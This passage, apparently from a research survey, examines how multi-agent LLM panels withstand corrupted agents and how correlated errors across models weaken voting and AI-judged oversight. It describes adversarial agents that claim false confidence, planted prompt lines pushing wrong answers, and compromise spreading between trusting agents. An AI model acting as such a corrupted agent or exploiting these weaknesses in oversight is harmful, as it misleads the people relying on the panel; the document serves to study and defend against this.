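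The same argument works for larger panels if each of the three agents stands for a third of the members. With unsigned messages, agreement therefore requires fewer than a third of the members to be corrupted, so seven agents can tolerate two corrupted ones. Digital signatures help because C could show B the signed message it received from A but couldn't forge a different one.

When each agent submits one ballot to a trusted counter, a corrupted agent can't report different votes to different agents. If there are two options and every honest agent votes for the correct one, that option wins whenever honest agents are the majority. A group of five agents can then tolerate two corrupted ones, and a group of seven can tolerate three.

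Honest agents also make mistakes, and each mistake leaves room for one fewer corrupted vote. Suppose each honest agent is independently right 90% of the time. With five honest agents, the majority is right 99.1% of the time. If one of the five is corrupted and always votes wrong, at least three of the other four must be right, which happens 94.8% of the time. If two are corrupted, all three others must be right, which happens only 72.9% of the time, so the panel is less reliable than a single honest agent even though most of its members are honest.

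*Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (Jo and Park, 2025) describes a system that needs only an honest majority and has no central counter. It relies instead on signatures, a known limit on message delays, and a broadcast protocol that ensures every honest agent receives the same messages. One group of agents writes answers, and another scores each answer on five criteria. The system combines the scores with a geometric median, the point whose total distance to all the reported scores is smallest. For a single criterion, this is the ordinary median. If three honest evaluators give an answer 15, 16 and 17 on that criterion and two corrupted ones give it 0, the mean drops to 9.6, while the median is 15.

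Jo and Park contrast this with protocols in which a leader proposes an answer and the others vote on it, sometimes with a two-thirds threshold. A corrupted leader can waste a whole round, and a mediocre proposal can win even though another agent had a better answer.

These protocols assume that honest agents follow the rules, which language models don't always do. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) asked agents to agree on a number when none had a stake in which one they chose. The agents often failed even when none were corrupted, and larger groups did worse. Most failures were stalls and timeouts, not agreement on a corrupted value. The number of corrupted agents can also grow. In *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, Chu (2026) warns that one compromised agent can pass malicious intent to others that trust it, and so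 compromise a whole network.

### Six bad members out of seven

Some experiments seem to far exceed these limits. *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that seven agents could still reach the right joint answer when six were "malicious". The group solved nine of ten school arithmetic problems from GSM8K when every agent could talk to every other, and between seven and nine with other patterns of communication.

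But the "malicious" agents had the same honest instructions as the good agent. They ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, an older and weaker model than the good agent's GPT-4o-mini. Zheng and colleagues also picked the questions to separate strong models from weak ones. Even so, in one of their fully connected tests, 70% of the agents' first answers on arithmetic were right (49 of 70). The good agent gave at most ten of those, so the six "malicious" agents must have been right at least 39 times out of 60. On many questions, then, the good agent can't have faced a wrong majority.

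Arithmetic also suits this kind of exchange because an agent can check a calculation it wouldn't have produced itself. If one neighbour's working adds up and another's doesn't, the number of neighbours on each side matters less. Agents can't check judgements about safety in this way. In the same fully connected test, their joint answer was right on only three of ten questions from XSTest, which tests whether models refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous.

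In that test, each agent reported its confidence in its answer. Agents first adopted a neighbour's answer if that neighbour was more confident. The system then chose the answer with the highest average confidence, using the number of supporters only to break ties. Under this rule, one dishonest agent that reports a confidence of 1.0 beats six honest agents that report 0.9.

*Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) tested that weakness. Each panel had four strong honest agents, two weaker honest ones, and one adversary that always claimed full confidence. The confidence method got 35–43% of competition mathematics problems right and 17–27% of commonsense questions. In the paper's own method, each agent scores the messages it receives, discards the worst, and revises its answer using the rest. This method got 79–80% right on the mathematics and 73–83%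 on the commonsense questions. The strong agents had started at about 80% on the mathematics, so the method preserved their accuracy there without improving it much.

Zheng and colleagues also tried a version that uses a small classifier to estimate from a model's internal activations whether its answer is right, instead of asking agents how confident they are. With six weak agents out of seven, this produced the right joint answer on all ten questions in both tasks. The classifier was trained on answers already marked right or wrong, so the result shows what a trained grader can add to a panel but is little evidence about counting votes.

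### The majority barrier

*The Consensus Trap* (2026) proves that no way of counting votes can withstand both a corrupted minority and a slight corrupted majority, although these experiments appear to show that happening. The theorem applies to rules that use only the agents' final answers and that treat all agents alike and all options alike. It assumes that honest agents give the right answer and that corrupted agents all give the same wrong one. A rule withstands a corrupted minority if it picks the right answer more than half the time whenever fewer than half the agents are corrupted. It withstands a slight corrupted majority if it picks the right answer at least half the time when just over half are corrupted.

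Suppose three of five agents answer "approve" and two answer "reject". If "approve" is right and the two who answered "reject" are corrupted, a rule that withstands a corrupted minority must choose "approve" more than half the time. Now suppose "reject" is right and the three who answered "approve" are corrupted. The ballots are the same, and the rule can't favour particular agents or a particular option, so it still chooses "approve", now the wrong answer, more than half the time.

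The barrier applies to rules that choose at random as well as to deterministic ones. A more complex formula for processing the same ballots can't avoid it without dropping one of the conditions. For example, a rule that pays an invoice only if all five agents approve doesn't treat the options alike. It stops a fraudulent payment even if four agents are corrupted, but a single corrupted agent can block every honest payment. A system can also give more weight to agents with a better record, or use information beyond the agents' final answers.

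### Taking turns on one line of reasoning

*The Consensus Trap* tests a method that uses more than the agents' final answers. Agents take turns extending the same solution, each adding up to 100 tokens, so an honest agent can point out a mistake in time to correct it. The system produces five such solutions and takes a majority vote over their answers.

Each panel in the experiments had five agents running on the same model. The corrupted agents' prompts had an extra line expressing confidence in a particular wrong answer. The table gives accuracy in per cent for four combinations of model and task. In the tracking task, agents work out where seven objects end up after a series of swaps. The algebra task consists of multiple-choice word problems.

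| Model and task | Corrupted agents | Majority vote | Taking turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B, tracking | 2 | 93.0 | 94.5 |
| | 3 | 0.8 | 89.1 |
| | 4 | 0.0 | 65.6 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, algebra | 2 | 77.8 | 79.0 |
| | 3 | 11.1 | 68.5 |
| | 4 | 3.7 | 46.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, algebra | 2 | 81.2 | 64.1 |
| | 3 | 17.2 | 54.7 |
| | 4 | 9.4 | 35.9 |
| Llama-4-Scout, tracking | 2 | 95.3 | 91.4 |
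| | 3 | 92.2 | 89.8 |
| | 4 | 83.6 | 85.9 |

With Llama-3.3-70B on the tracking task, adding a third corrupted agent cut the accuracy of voting from 93.0% to 0.8%, while taking turns still reached 89.1%. Across five models and six tasks, with three or four corrupted agents, taking turns beat voting by an average of 25.1 percentage points.

With one or two corrupted agents, the average difference was only 0.1 points, and taking turns was sometimes much worse. It lowered Qwen2.5-Coder's algebra score by 17.1 points with two corrupted agents. With three, taking turns didn't improve Llama-4-Scout's score on the tracking task, because the planted line had little effect on its answers. Even with that line in all five prompts, the model was right 78.1% of the time.

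The researchers measured how each turn changed the odds of the right answer against the planted one on 32 algebra questions, to see why an honest minority could prevail. An honest turn raised the log odds by 0.352 on average and a corrupted turn lowered them by 0.047, so two honest turns and three corrupted ones gave a net gain of about 0.56. Merely asserting that option C is right does little to undo a correct equation that is already written down.

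Debate, in which agents read one another's finished answers and revise them, helped much less. It beat voting by 4.0 points when most agents were corrupted but lost by 5.2 points when few were.

The attack in these experiments was fairly mild. The corrupted agents had a fixed instruction and didn't adapt to the method, and every task had a checkable answer. An attacker who knew that the agents took turns could write false corrections that look like honest ones, and on a question of judgement the next agent might have no way to tell them apart. RobustRAG also depends on malicious text reaching only one group's answer, and taking turns removes that separation because every agent reads whatever the corrupted ones write.

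### What the honest voters still have to get right

The margin guarantee means that an attacker can't change the winner, but the winner may still be wrong. If the seven groups in the 7–2–1 example all repeat a common misconception, two corrupted groups can't overturn the wrong answer, and neither can the two groups that found the right one. Xiang and colleagues could leave such cases out of their 71% figure only because they had the correct answers to compare with, which a system in use doesn't have.

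The other guarantees depend on the same assumption in different forms. SmoothLLM works only if most altered copies of the prompt are harmless. With a trusted counter, the honest agents who have the right answer must outnumber all the others. Taking turns can work with fewer such agents, but at least one agent on the panel must still be able to see the mistake.

On a yes-or-no question, a wrong vote from an honest agent does as much damage as one from a corrupted agent. A panel of five can tolerate two wrong votes in total, whatever their cause, but a weakness that all five share can produce more than two at once. On the trap questions described earlier, five honest voters reach a correct majority only 5.8% of the time, so the panel usually fails even without an attacker.

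## Do different language models make the same mistakes?

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often different models make the same mistakes, using three sets of answers. The first came from a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. There, 349 models answered 12,032 multiple-choice questions, most with ten options. The second came from HELM, a Stanford leaderboard on which 71 models answered 14,042 questions with four options each. For the third, Kim and colleagues had 20 models score how well each of 60 résumés fitted each of 30 job descriptions, and scored 450 of the 1,800 pairs by hand.

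Two good models agree on most questions because both are right, so their overall agreement is a poor measure of shared errors. Kim and colleagues therefore counted how often two models chose the same wrong answer on questions that both got wrong. Models that picked at random among the wrong options would agree a third of the time on HELM and 12.7% of the time on Hugging Face. The actual averages were 60% on HELM and 42.3% on Hugging Face. Every pair of models on Hugging Face agreed more often than chance, as did 97.5% of pairs on HELM.

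A résumé has no single correct score, so errors on that task were measured as the difference between each model's score and the human one. For a typical pair of models from different companies, these differences had a correlation of about 0.65.

### Which models share the most errors?

Kim and colleagues used a regression to estimate how much each characteristic of a pair of models adds to their agreement when the other characteristics stay the same. The first two columns below give agreement when both models are wrong, and the third gives the correlation between their résumé scores.

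| | Hugging Face | HELM | Résumés |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected by chance | 0.127 | 0.333 | 0 |
| Unrelated pair of average accuracy | 0.398 | 0.602 | 0.653 |
| Added if the developer is the same | 0.066 | 0.022 | 0.021 (not significant) |
| Added if the architecture is the same | 0.076 | no data | no data |
| Added if both are one standard deviation more accurate | 0.050 | 0.136 | 0.086 |

Models that share a developer and architecture make the same mistakes more often, but models that share neither still do so well above chance. On Hugging Face, when two models with different developers and architectures both answer a question incorrectly, they give the same wrong answer 39.8% of the time, which is 27 points above chance. Sharing both adds another 14 points. On HELM, sharing a developer adds only 2 points, while higher accuracy in both models adds almost 14. A panel of the best model from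 each of five companies therefore avoids the small effect of a shared developer on HELM, but increases the larger effect of accuracy.

Some models from different companies may also be related. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues know of no publicly stated connection between them. A buyer who relied on company names would count them as two independent voters.

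### What shared errors do to grading and hiring

Shared errors distort the results when one model grades another. Kim and colleagues simulated this by taking one strong model at a time and using its answers as the answer key for all the others. The judge then marks a wrong answer as right whenever it has made the same mistake. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, often by more if they came from the same company. It also underrated models more accurate than itself, because it marked their right answers as wrong on questions it had got wrong.

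Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found a similar effect with judges that read written answers. They gave 39 models 8,707 questions without answer options, and nine judge models marked each answer right or wrong without seeing the solution. They used the multiple-choice versions of the same questions to measure how similar each model's mistakes were to each judge's. Judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes were more like their own, and this held for all nine judges after controlling for the graded model's accuracy (partial correlations of 0.35 to 0.65).

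In one case, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, even though the Llama model scored higher on the multiple-choice versions (51% against 41%). Verga and colleagues meant their juries to dilute a judge's favouritism towards its own answers. Goel and colleagues' result suggests that leaving a model off the jury that grades it isn't enough, because a judge from another company may also favour it if the two make similar mistakes.

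Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which each firm interviews the quarter of applicants that it ranks highest. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, only 0.75²⁰, or 0.3%, of applicants would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants may have been unsuited to the job, but the gap shows that 20 screenings by different models are far from independent.

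In a further simulation, each firm could hire one person, and Kim and colleagues used their own scores to judge who was best qualified. Firms did worst when they all used the same model. They did best with the latest model from each company, because those models were more accurate than randomly chosen ones, though also more correlated.

### Do errors grow more alike as models improve?

The regression suggests that they do, and Goel and colleagues tested this more directly. They sorted 130 models from the Hugging Face leaderboard into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group. They excluded pairs from the same developer so that similarities between a developer's own models couldn't produce the result. On two sets of difficult questions, MMLU-Pro and BIG-Bench Hard, more accurate models made more similar mistakes, even after adjusting for the agreement expected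 from accuracy alone.

Mistakes in the answer key could create a false trend of this kind. Suppose 3% of a test's official answers are wrong, and two models err independently, choosing at random among three wrong options. If each model's true accuracy is 60%, they give the same answer on 36% of the questions where both are marked wrong. If it is 93%, the figure rises to 83%. At that accuracy, on most of the questions where both are marked wrong, both gave the true answer and the key was wrong.

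This could explain part of the effect of accuracy on HELM, whose questions the strongest models mostly get right. It is a weaker explanation for the trend on MMLU-Pro, where even Llama-3.1-70B, a strong model in the study, was right only about half the time. A flawed standard also affects the résumé scores. If the human scorer gives one applicant an oddly low mark, every model appears to err in the same direction.

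### Why do models share errors?

Common ancestry is the best documented cause of shared errors. Its effect appears in the regression and in cases such as two Llama models, one built on the other, that agreed on 97% of the questions they both got wrong. But ancestry can't fully explain shared errors, because models with no known relationship also agree far more often than they would by chance.

Shared training data is a plausible reason for the rest, though the evidence is mostly indirect. A clean test would be to train otherwise identical models on separate data and compare their mistakes. Kim and colleagues and Goel and colleagues instead compared finished models, whose data, developers and training methods varied together.

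The evidence is a little better that instruction tuning, the further training that teaches a model to follow requests, makes models' mistakes more alike. Goel and colleagues found that mistakes became more similar as accuracy rose, and that this trend was steeper among tuned models than untuned ones. Their measure of similarity is 0 when two models agree as often as independent models of the same accuracy would, and its maximum is 1. The score for Falcon3 and Llama 3.1, which come from different developers, was 0.042 before tuning and 0.173 after it. Goel and colleagues suggest that developers may tune on similar sets of instructions. Part of the increase may come from confidence, because the measure uses the probability that each model gives to each option, and tuning can push those probabilities towards 0 or 1.

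Goel and colleagues also tested a version of Falcon3 built on Mamba, an alternative to the transformer design that most language models use. They conclude that architecture may matter less than training data and tuning. This is uncertain, because the tuned Mamba version scored only 0.067 with Llama, compared with 0.173 for the tuned transformer version. One Mamba model is too few to confirm or refute their conclusion.

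Difficulty alone doesn't make models choose the same wrong option, though hard questions do make them fail together, as the trap questions did earlier. Goel and colleagues found nearly the same similarity between models on easy and hard questions, with a slight rise on the hardest.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested in another way whether difficult items explain the shared errors. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, on 1,000 items that 100 people had each labelled. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39. Kohli then shuffled each model's errors among items on which people had disagreed to a similar degree, which keeps the effect of difficulty but breaks any other link between the models, and the correlation fell to 0.06. This rules out difficulty for people as the main cause,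 but some items may be easy for people and hard for language models.

### Tempting options and favourite letters

Some wrong answers are more attractive than others. If one wrong option on every HELM question attracted 75% of the models that err, and the other two split the rest, two models choosing independently would agree on about 60% of their joint errors, which is the average that Kim and colleagues found. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. So agreement well above one third doesn't by itself show that two models have anything in common beyond the question. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that some wrong answers may be closer to correct and so attract the more accurate models.

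The vote fails in the same way whether the models share a flaw or the question leads them all to the same wrong answer. But the cause matters when choosing a panel, because a less closely related model may not help if it is also likely to give that wrong answer.

In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) compared 38 models from 20 providers on ten benchmarks. For each pair, they estimated chance agreement from the other 36 models' wrong answers, so that a wrong answer common to all the models wouldn't count as a link between the two. They also collected the models' responses to 100 open-ended chat prompts and measured how much better two models' responses compressed together than apart, a sign of shared structure in the text. Pairs with more distinct responses shared fewer wrong answers on all ten benchmarks, after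 controlling for accuracy and similarity of meaning. The association was modest (average partial correlation −0.22).

Some models therefore make the same mistakes more often than tempting wrong answers can explain. The method can't show why models in general agree so often, because its baseline also includes any error that the whole group learned from the same data.

Models may also favour certain letters when they guess. In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, Ali (2026) studied which questions 24 models tended to get right or wrong together. Apart from overall skill, the largest pattern was a preference among answer letters. When Ali rotated the options, the pattern stayed with the letter, not the question. But it depended on a single small model, Llama-3.2-1B, and only a smaller excess remained when that model was removed.

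*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared stronger models, GPT-4.1 and several Claude models, on 46 hard science questions, using a baseline that kept each model's own preferences among the options. GPT-4.1 and the Claude models still appeared to share some confident wrong answers. The sample is too small to prove much, and one comparison, with only 12 shared errors, was not statistically significant.

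### Agreement when there is no right answer

In *Consensus is Not Verification*, Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) gave models 10,000 prompts, each containing 32 random characters and an instruction to choose A, B, C or D. No choice is correct, so shared knowledge or shared false beliefs can't explain any agreement. Several pairs of models still agreed more often than chance, with a Cohen's kappa of up to 0.35. The pattern was similar whether the models always chose their most probable token or chose more randomly.

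The models must have reacted to the random strings in similar ways to produce this result. They might, for instance, tend to choose B when the string contains a B. A shared bias toward one letter can't explain the result, because kappa subtracts the agreement expected from how often each model chooses each letter.

Denisov-Blanch and colleagues attribute the agreement to biases built into the models' weights rather than to shared knowledge. Those biases could still come from common training data, since models could pick up the same habits of guessing from the same text. On ordinary questions, such habits probably matter most when a model has little information about the answer. The size of the effect also varied between pairs of models, and 0.35 was the highest value, not the average.

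### Is multiple choice the problem?

Most of these measurements come from multiple-choice tests, which limit wrong answers to a few options. Models can also make the same mistake on open-ended questions, which have countless possible wrong answers, because some slips in calculation are easy to make. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues tested models on MATH, a set of competition mathematics questions without answer options. On 53% of the questions that more than one model got wrong, the models gave the same wrong answer.

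Multiple choice can also hide joint failures. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, asked a large group of models the same 79 graduate-level science questions with and without answer options. With options, each question was answered correctly by at least one model. Without them, all the models failed on 10 of the 79. Average accuracy also fell from 66% to 51%, so part of the difference is that the questions were harder without options. A large group choosing from options will also usually include a model that guesses correctly. A panel of five models graded the written answers, so errors shared by the graders could have affected the count of joint failures.

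The correlation is even higher in forecasting. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini predicted the outcomes of 568 questions, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. According to the paper, the usual range for human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3. Some of this correlation comes from the events themselves. When something happens that nobody could have foreseen, every sensible forecast is wrong in the same direction, even if the forecasters have no sources in common.

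### Has the trend held for newer models?

Developers have since replaced most of the models in the two 2025 studies. Newer models still share many errors, but nobody appears to have repeated Goel and colleagues' comparison of weaker and stronger models using models released in 2026, so it isn't clear whether errors are still growing more alike.

Chen measured error correlation among 15 models from nine families, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The table gives the average correlations and the maximum number of effective votes that a very large panel could have with one model from each family (1/*r*, where *r* is the average correlation between families).

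| Questions | Same family | Different families | Ceiling on effective votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mix of easier benchmarks | 0.53 | 0.46 | 2.2 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.40 | 0.38 | 2.6 |

Chen warns that benchmarks that models have nearly mastered inflate the correlation, so the figure for MMLU-Pro is probably the better guide. On MMLU-Pro, choosing models from different families lowered the correlation by only 0.02.

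Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) found a larger benefit from mixing model families in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, a study of 15 openly available models. They trained simple classifiers to detect from a model's internal activity whether it treated a claim as true. The average error correlation was 0.36 for pairs from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families. Yet the share of false claims that both models accepted hardly changed, at 9.8% within families and 8.9% across them. With a second type of classifier, the share was slightly higher across families (8.9%) than within them (8.4%).

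The reason is that correlation is only one part of joint failure. If two models each accept a false claim with probability *q* and their errors have correlation *r*, both accept it with probability

*q*² + *r* *q*(1 − *q*).

Less correlation shrinks the second term, but a less accurate partner increases *q* and can cancel the gain. Gorbett and colleagues estimate that the lower correlation from mixing families reduced joint acceptance by about one percentage point, while the rate of joint acceptance ranged from 0.5% to 29% across pairs. Someone choosing a second model to check the first would therefore learn more from the second model's error rate on similar claims than from who developed it.

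## Does voting make answers more accurate when nobody is attacking?

Whether voting improves accuracy depends on what you compare it with. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, a benchmark from October 2026, 15 models answered 305 multiple-choice questions. The vote of all 15 was right on 84.3% of them, about six points below the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, which was right on 90.5%. The researchers conclude that majority voting does not help. But the vote did better than 11 of the 15 models, and it was almost ten points above the average model, which was right on 74.6%.

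A majority vote among fifteen independent voters, each right 75% of the time, would be right about 98% of the time, so shared errors lowered this panel's accuracy a lot. The failing models chose the same wrong option 87% of the time, as noted earlier, so the right answer could seldom win with a minority of the votes.

At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, while the vote was right on 84.3%, a gap the researchers attribute to correlated errors. But 98.4% is a poor target, because if 15 models guessed at random among four options, at least one would be right 98.7% of the time, and no way of counting votes could identify which one. No panel could have known the answers to some of the hardest questions, because they concerned a document the models didn't have or a court ruling from after their training.

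### How often does a vote beat its best member?

In *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?*, Kim (2026; not the Kim who led the study of leaderboards and résumés) formed every possible panel of three from pools of 20 to 30 models. The majority vote was more accurate than the panel's best member in 9.95% of panels on MMLU-Pro, 4.68% on TruthfulQA (whose questions invite common misconceptions) and 0.61% on MuSiQue (whose questions require combining facts from several passages). On average, the vote scored 3.7, 2.7 and 7.1 points below the best member on these three benchmarks, respectively. Yet in every panel, another member correctly answered at least one question that the best member got wrong.

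For three voters, you can work out exactly when the vote wins. Let *D* be the share of questions that two members both get wrong, averaged over the three pairs, and let *F* be the share that all three get wrong. Adding up the three pairs counts a question once if two members fail it and three times if all three do. The majority is therefore wrong on

3*D* − 2*F*

of the questions, and it beats the best member only if this is less than the best member's own error rate. Suppose the best member is wrong on 20% of questions, each pair is wrong together on 10%, and all three are wrong on 5%. The majority is then wrong on 30% − 10% = 20%, so the vote only draws level.

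Kim's percentages also depend on how the panels were formed. Model accuracies in the MMLU-Pro pool ranged from about 40% to 92%, so many panels combined one strong model with two much weaker ones that could outvote it. Few designers would choose such a panel. Kim also counted a vote as right only if at least two of the three members were right, so a right answer with a single vote could never win.

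### Panels of similar strength

A vote is more likely to improve accuracy when its members are about equally accurate. On *BioEVAL* (2026), a benchmark of 359 multiple-choice questions in bioengineering, the best single model scored 90.0%, and so did a vote of the top three. Votes of the top five and the top seven both scored 91.1%, which is four more correct answers than the best model gave.

In *Let Large Language Models Judge Each Other* (2026), smaller open models answered medical questions. The best single model scored 77.7%, and one panel of three reached 78.9%. But other panels scored as low as 72.2%, and the pool included a model that scored only 43.7% on its own.

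Weak members don't always lower a vote's accuracy much. Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026), in *From Small to Large*, tested 12 models on 3,076 medical exam questions. Half were smaller models that scored 8.7 points lower than their larger counterparts, but the vote of all 12 still scored 88.0%, against 88.3% for the best model.

The largest gains come from marking the answers first and then searching many panels for the one that scores best. The best panel in the BioEVAL search scored 92.5%, and the best panel of four that Nananukul and Kejriwal found scored 89.4%. Among so many panels, some will do well by luck, so part of the lead would probably disappear on new questions. Nananukul and Kejriwal present their 89.4% as a limit on what any method of choosing members could achieve.

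To test whether variety helps when accuracy is equal, Tieman and Markou compared the 200 panels whose members differed most in how they wrote with panels of similar capability. The varied panels gave fewer wrong answers on all ten benchmarks and more right answers on nine. The effect was small. On MMLU-Pro, the varied panels gave 0.9 fewer wrong answers and 0.9 more right ones per 100 questions.

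On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, the varied panels gave 4.3 fewer wrong answers per 100 but also 1.2 fewer right ones, and left 5.5 more questions unanswered. On questions this hard, variety mostly made the panels less likely to settle on any answer. This can help as a defence, because a system can pass unanswered questions to a person, but it doesn't raise an accuracy score.

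### Twenty-five samples from one model

Denisov-Blanch and colleagues provide the best-known evidence against voting. They asked five open models yes-or-no questions from four sets and drew 25 samples per question from each model. The sets were BoolQ (factual questions), Com2Sense (whether a described situation makes sense), the yes-or-no questions from Humanity's Last Exam, and forecasts of events that happened after the models' training. None of these tasks had a verifier.

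The table gives the accuracy of a single sample, in per cent, followed by the accuracy of the majority of 25.

| Model | BoolQ | Humanity's Last Exam | Com2Sense | Forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 61.1 → 61.0 | 27.3 → 28.7 | not reported | 52.6 → 53.8 |
| GPT-oss-20B | 74.0 → 79.9 | 10.1 → 11.7 | 62.5 → 38.9 | 50.1 → 49.3 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 80.1 → 80.0 | 11.7 → 8.7 | 65.0 → 41.2 | 49.3 → 45.4 |
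| Qwen3-32B | 74.8 → 77.0 | 28.2 → 25.1 | 51.7 → 28.3 | 49.8 → 50.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 69.9 → 69.9 | 21.4 → 20.2 | 75.6 → 77.1 | 51.8 → 52.1 |

Condorcet's theorem predicts no gain on two of these sets, because the models were right about half the time on the forecasts and far less than half the time on Humanity's Last Exam. When voters are right that rarely, a majority of independent voters does worse than a single one. BoolQ is the fairer test, since the theorem predicts a gain there. If GPT-oss-20B's samples had been independent, a majority of 25 would have been right more than 99% of the time. It was right 79.9% of the time, up from 74.0% for a single sample, and three of the five models gained nothing. With only 100 questions, the uncertainty is about eight points either way, so the study could easily have missed a small gain.

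The large drops on Com2Sense are hard to explain. The average sample was right 62.5% of the time but the majority was right on only 38.9% of questions, so many votes must have been close. Close votes should often change when the models answer again. But when Denisov-Blanch and colleagues changed the sampling temperature, which controls how randomly the models choose tokens, the leading answer on Com2Sense flipped in only 1.5% of cases. The two accuracy figures may therefore not measure the same thing, and the drops are weak evidence that voting does harm.

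Across all four sets, raising the temperature from 0.7 to 1.0 changed the leading answer in 2.9% of cases. A designer who makes the same model more random to get a second opinion will therefore almost always get the same answer. A model that is reliably right would also give stable majorities, so the low rate doesn't by itself show that the answers are wrong.

The study tried four other ways of combining the samples. One takes the single most confident answer, another weights votes by confidence, and a third weights them by how popular the model expects its answer to be. The fourth, called "surprisingly popular", picks the answer that gets more votes than the voters predicted. For example, if 80% of people say that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania but the group predicted that 92% would, the rule correctly picks "no".

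None of the five rules helped consistently, even with the votes of all five models pooled. Weighting by expected popularity raised Gemma's score on BoolQ to 69.9%, about nine points above its plain majority, but lowered GPT-oss-20B's to 66.9%, 13 points below its plain majority. The "surprisingly popular" rule needs a minority that knows the answer and expects most others to get it wrong, and these models rarely included such a minority.

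### Why mathematics gives a different result

In their self-consistency experiments, Wang and colleagues used the same method, drawing many samples from one model, and raised accuracy on school mathematics by 17.9 points. They only counted answers and used no verifier, so their gain can't be explained by verifiers filtering out wrong answers, which is how Denisov-Blanch and colleagues explain such successes in mathematics.

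The spread of wrong answers is a better explanation. Wrong votes cannot scatter over many answers on yes-or-no questions, so polling lacks the advantage described earlier, even though Denisov-Blanch and colleagues describe these questions as the most favourable case for it.

This advantage also has limits, because a model's errors can concentrate on one answer even when the number of possible answers is unlimited. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues drew 200 samples for each of 128 problems from MATH and did the same for AIME, a mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. On the MATH problems where the most common answer was wrong, that answer made up 65–87% of the wrong samples, depending on the model. On AIME, it made up 20–63%.

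### Does a large majority mean that the answer is right?

The share of votes that the winning answer receives also looks like a measure of confidence. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* tests how well this share predicts whether the answer is right. Fifty-three participants from a graduate computing course drew 50 samples per question from three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, or 265,000 in total. The questions came from AIME and from GPQA, which has graduate-level science questions with four options each.

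Greater agreement among samples went with greater accuracy in every test, but only weakly. The rank correlation between agreement and accuracy ranged from 0.20 to 0.59, where 1 would mean that greater agreement always came with a better chance of being right. The correlation was generally higher on AIME, where samples are unlikely to agree by chance.

Agreement among samples was the weakest sign of a correct answer for GPT-4.1, the model whose samples agreed most often. Its majority answer on GPQA was wrong 52% of the time overall and 48% of the time when at least 80% of samples agreed, which happened in 77% of cases. For GPT-4.1 mini, prompted to reason step by step, the error rate fell from 42% overall to 28% at that level of agreement.

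A smaller check on 48 GPQA questions found a similar pattern for newer models from Anthropic. Claude Opus 4.7 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time on 88% of the questions, and that answer was wrong on 36% of those. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was wrong on only 20% of the questions where it was that consistent.

Some of the agreement was unrelated to the content of the answers. When the researcher shuffled the options, GPT-4.1 mini's leading answer kept the same content on only 35% of the questions. Both GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini chose the letter D too rarely, whichever option it labelled. A few GPQA questions may have wrong official answers, which would make confident errors look more common than they are.

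Agreement was more useful for saving money, because a rule that stopped sampling once the answers converged needed an average of 19.8 samples instead of 50, with the same error rate. A large majority is therefore good evidence that more samples from the same model won't change the majority answer, even when it is poor evidence that the answer is right.

### Programs written separately

Software engineers have studied the same problem since the 1980s. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program without talking to each other, and the system runs all the versions and takes the majority output. The method relies on the versions failing on different inputs.

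Knight and Leveson tested this in their 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all the programs on the same million inputs and compared the results with those of a trusted program.

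Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of inputs. But two or more failed together on 1,255 inputs. If they had failed independently, this would have happened on about 126. Four programmers had compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives different results in borderline cases because the computer rounds its numbers. Others forgot that three points can lie on a line in more than one order. Programs from both universities shared faults, so a common teacher can't be the whole explanation.

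Knight and Leveson concluded that N-version programming may be less reliable than the theory of independent failures predicts, and advised against using it where failure could endanger lives until there was more evidence. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2000), in *N-version design Versus one Good Version*, used the same data to calculate what voting would have achieved. The average program failed on 698 inputs in a million, and the average panel of three failed on 37, 19 times fewer. If failures had been independent, the panel would have failed on about one in a million.

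The benefit varies with the programs and test conditions, however. Removing the worst program lowers the factor from 19 to 11, but removing the 15 worst raises it to 92. In another experiment with 20 programs, the factor ranged from 2 to 64 across six test conditions and was lowest where the programs were most reliable.

### The experiment repeated with coding agents

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of the students. They used 69 combinations of coding tool, model and programming language, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the 200 entry tests. On the million inputs, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with the 115 expected if their failures were independent.

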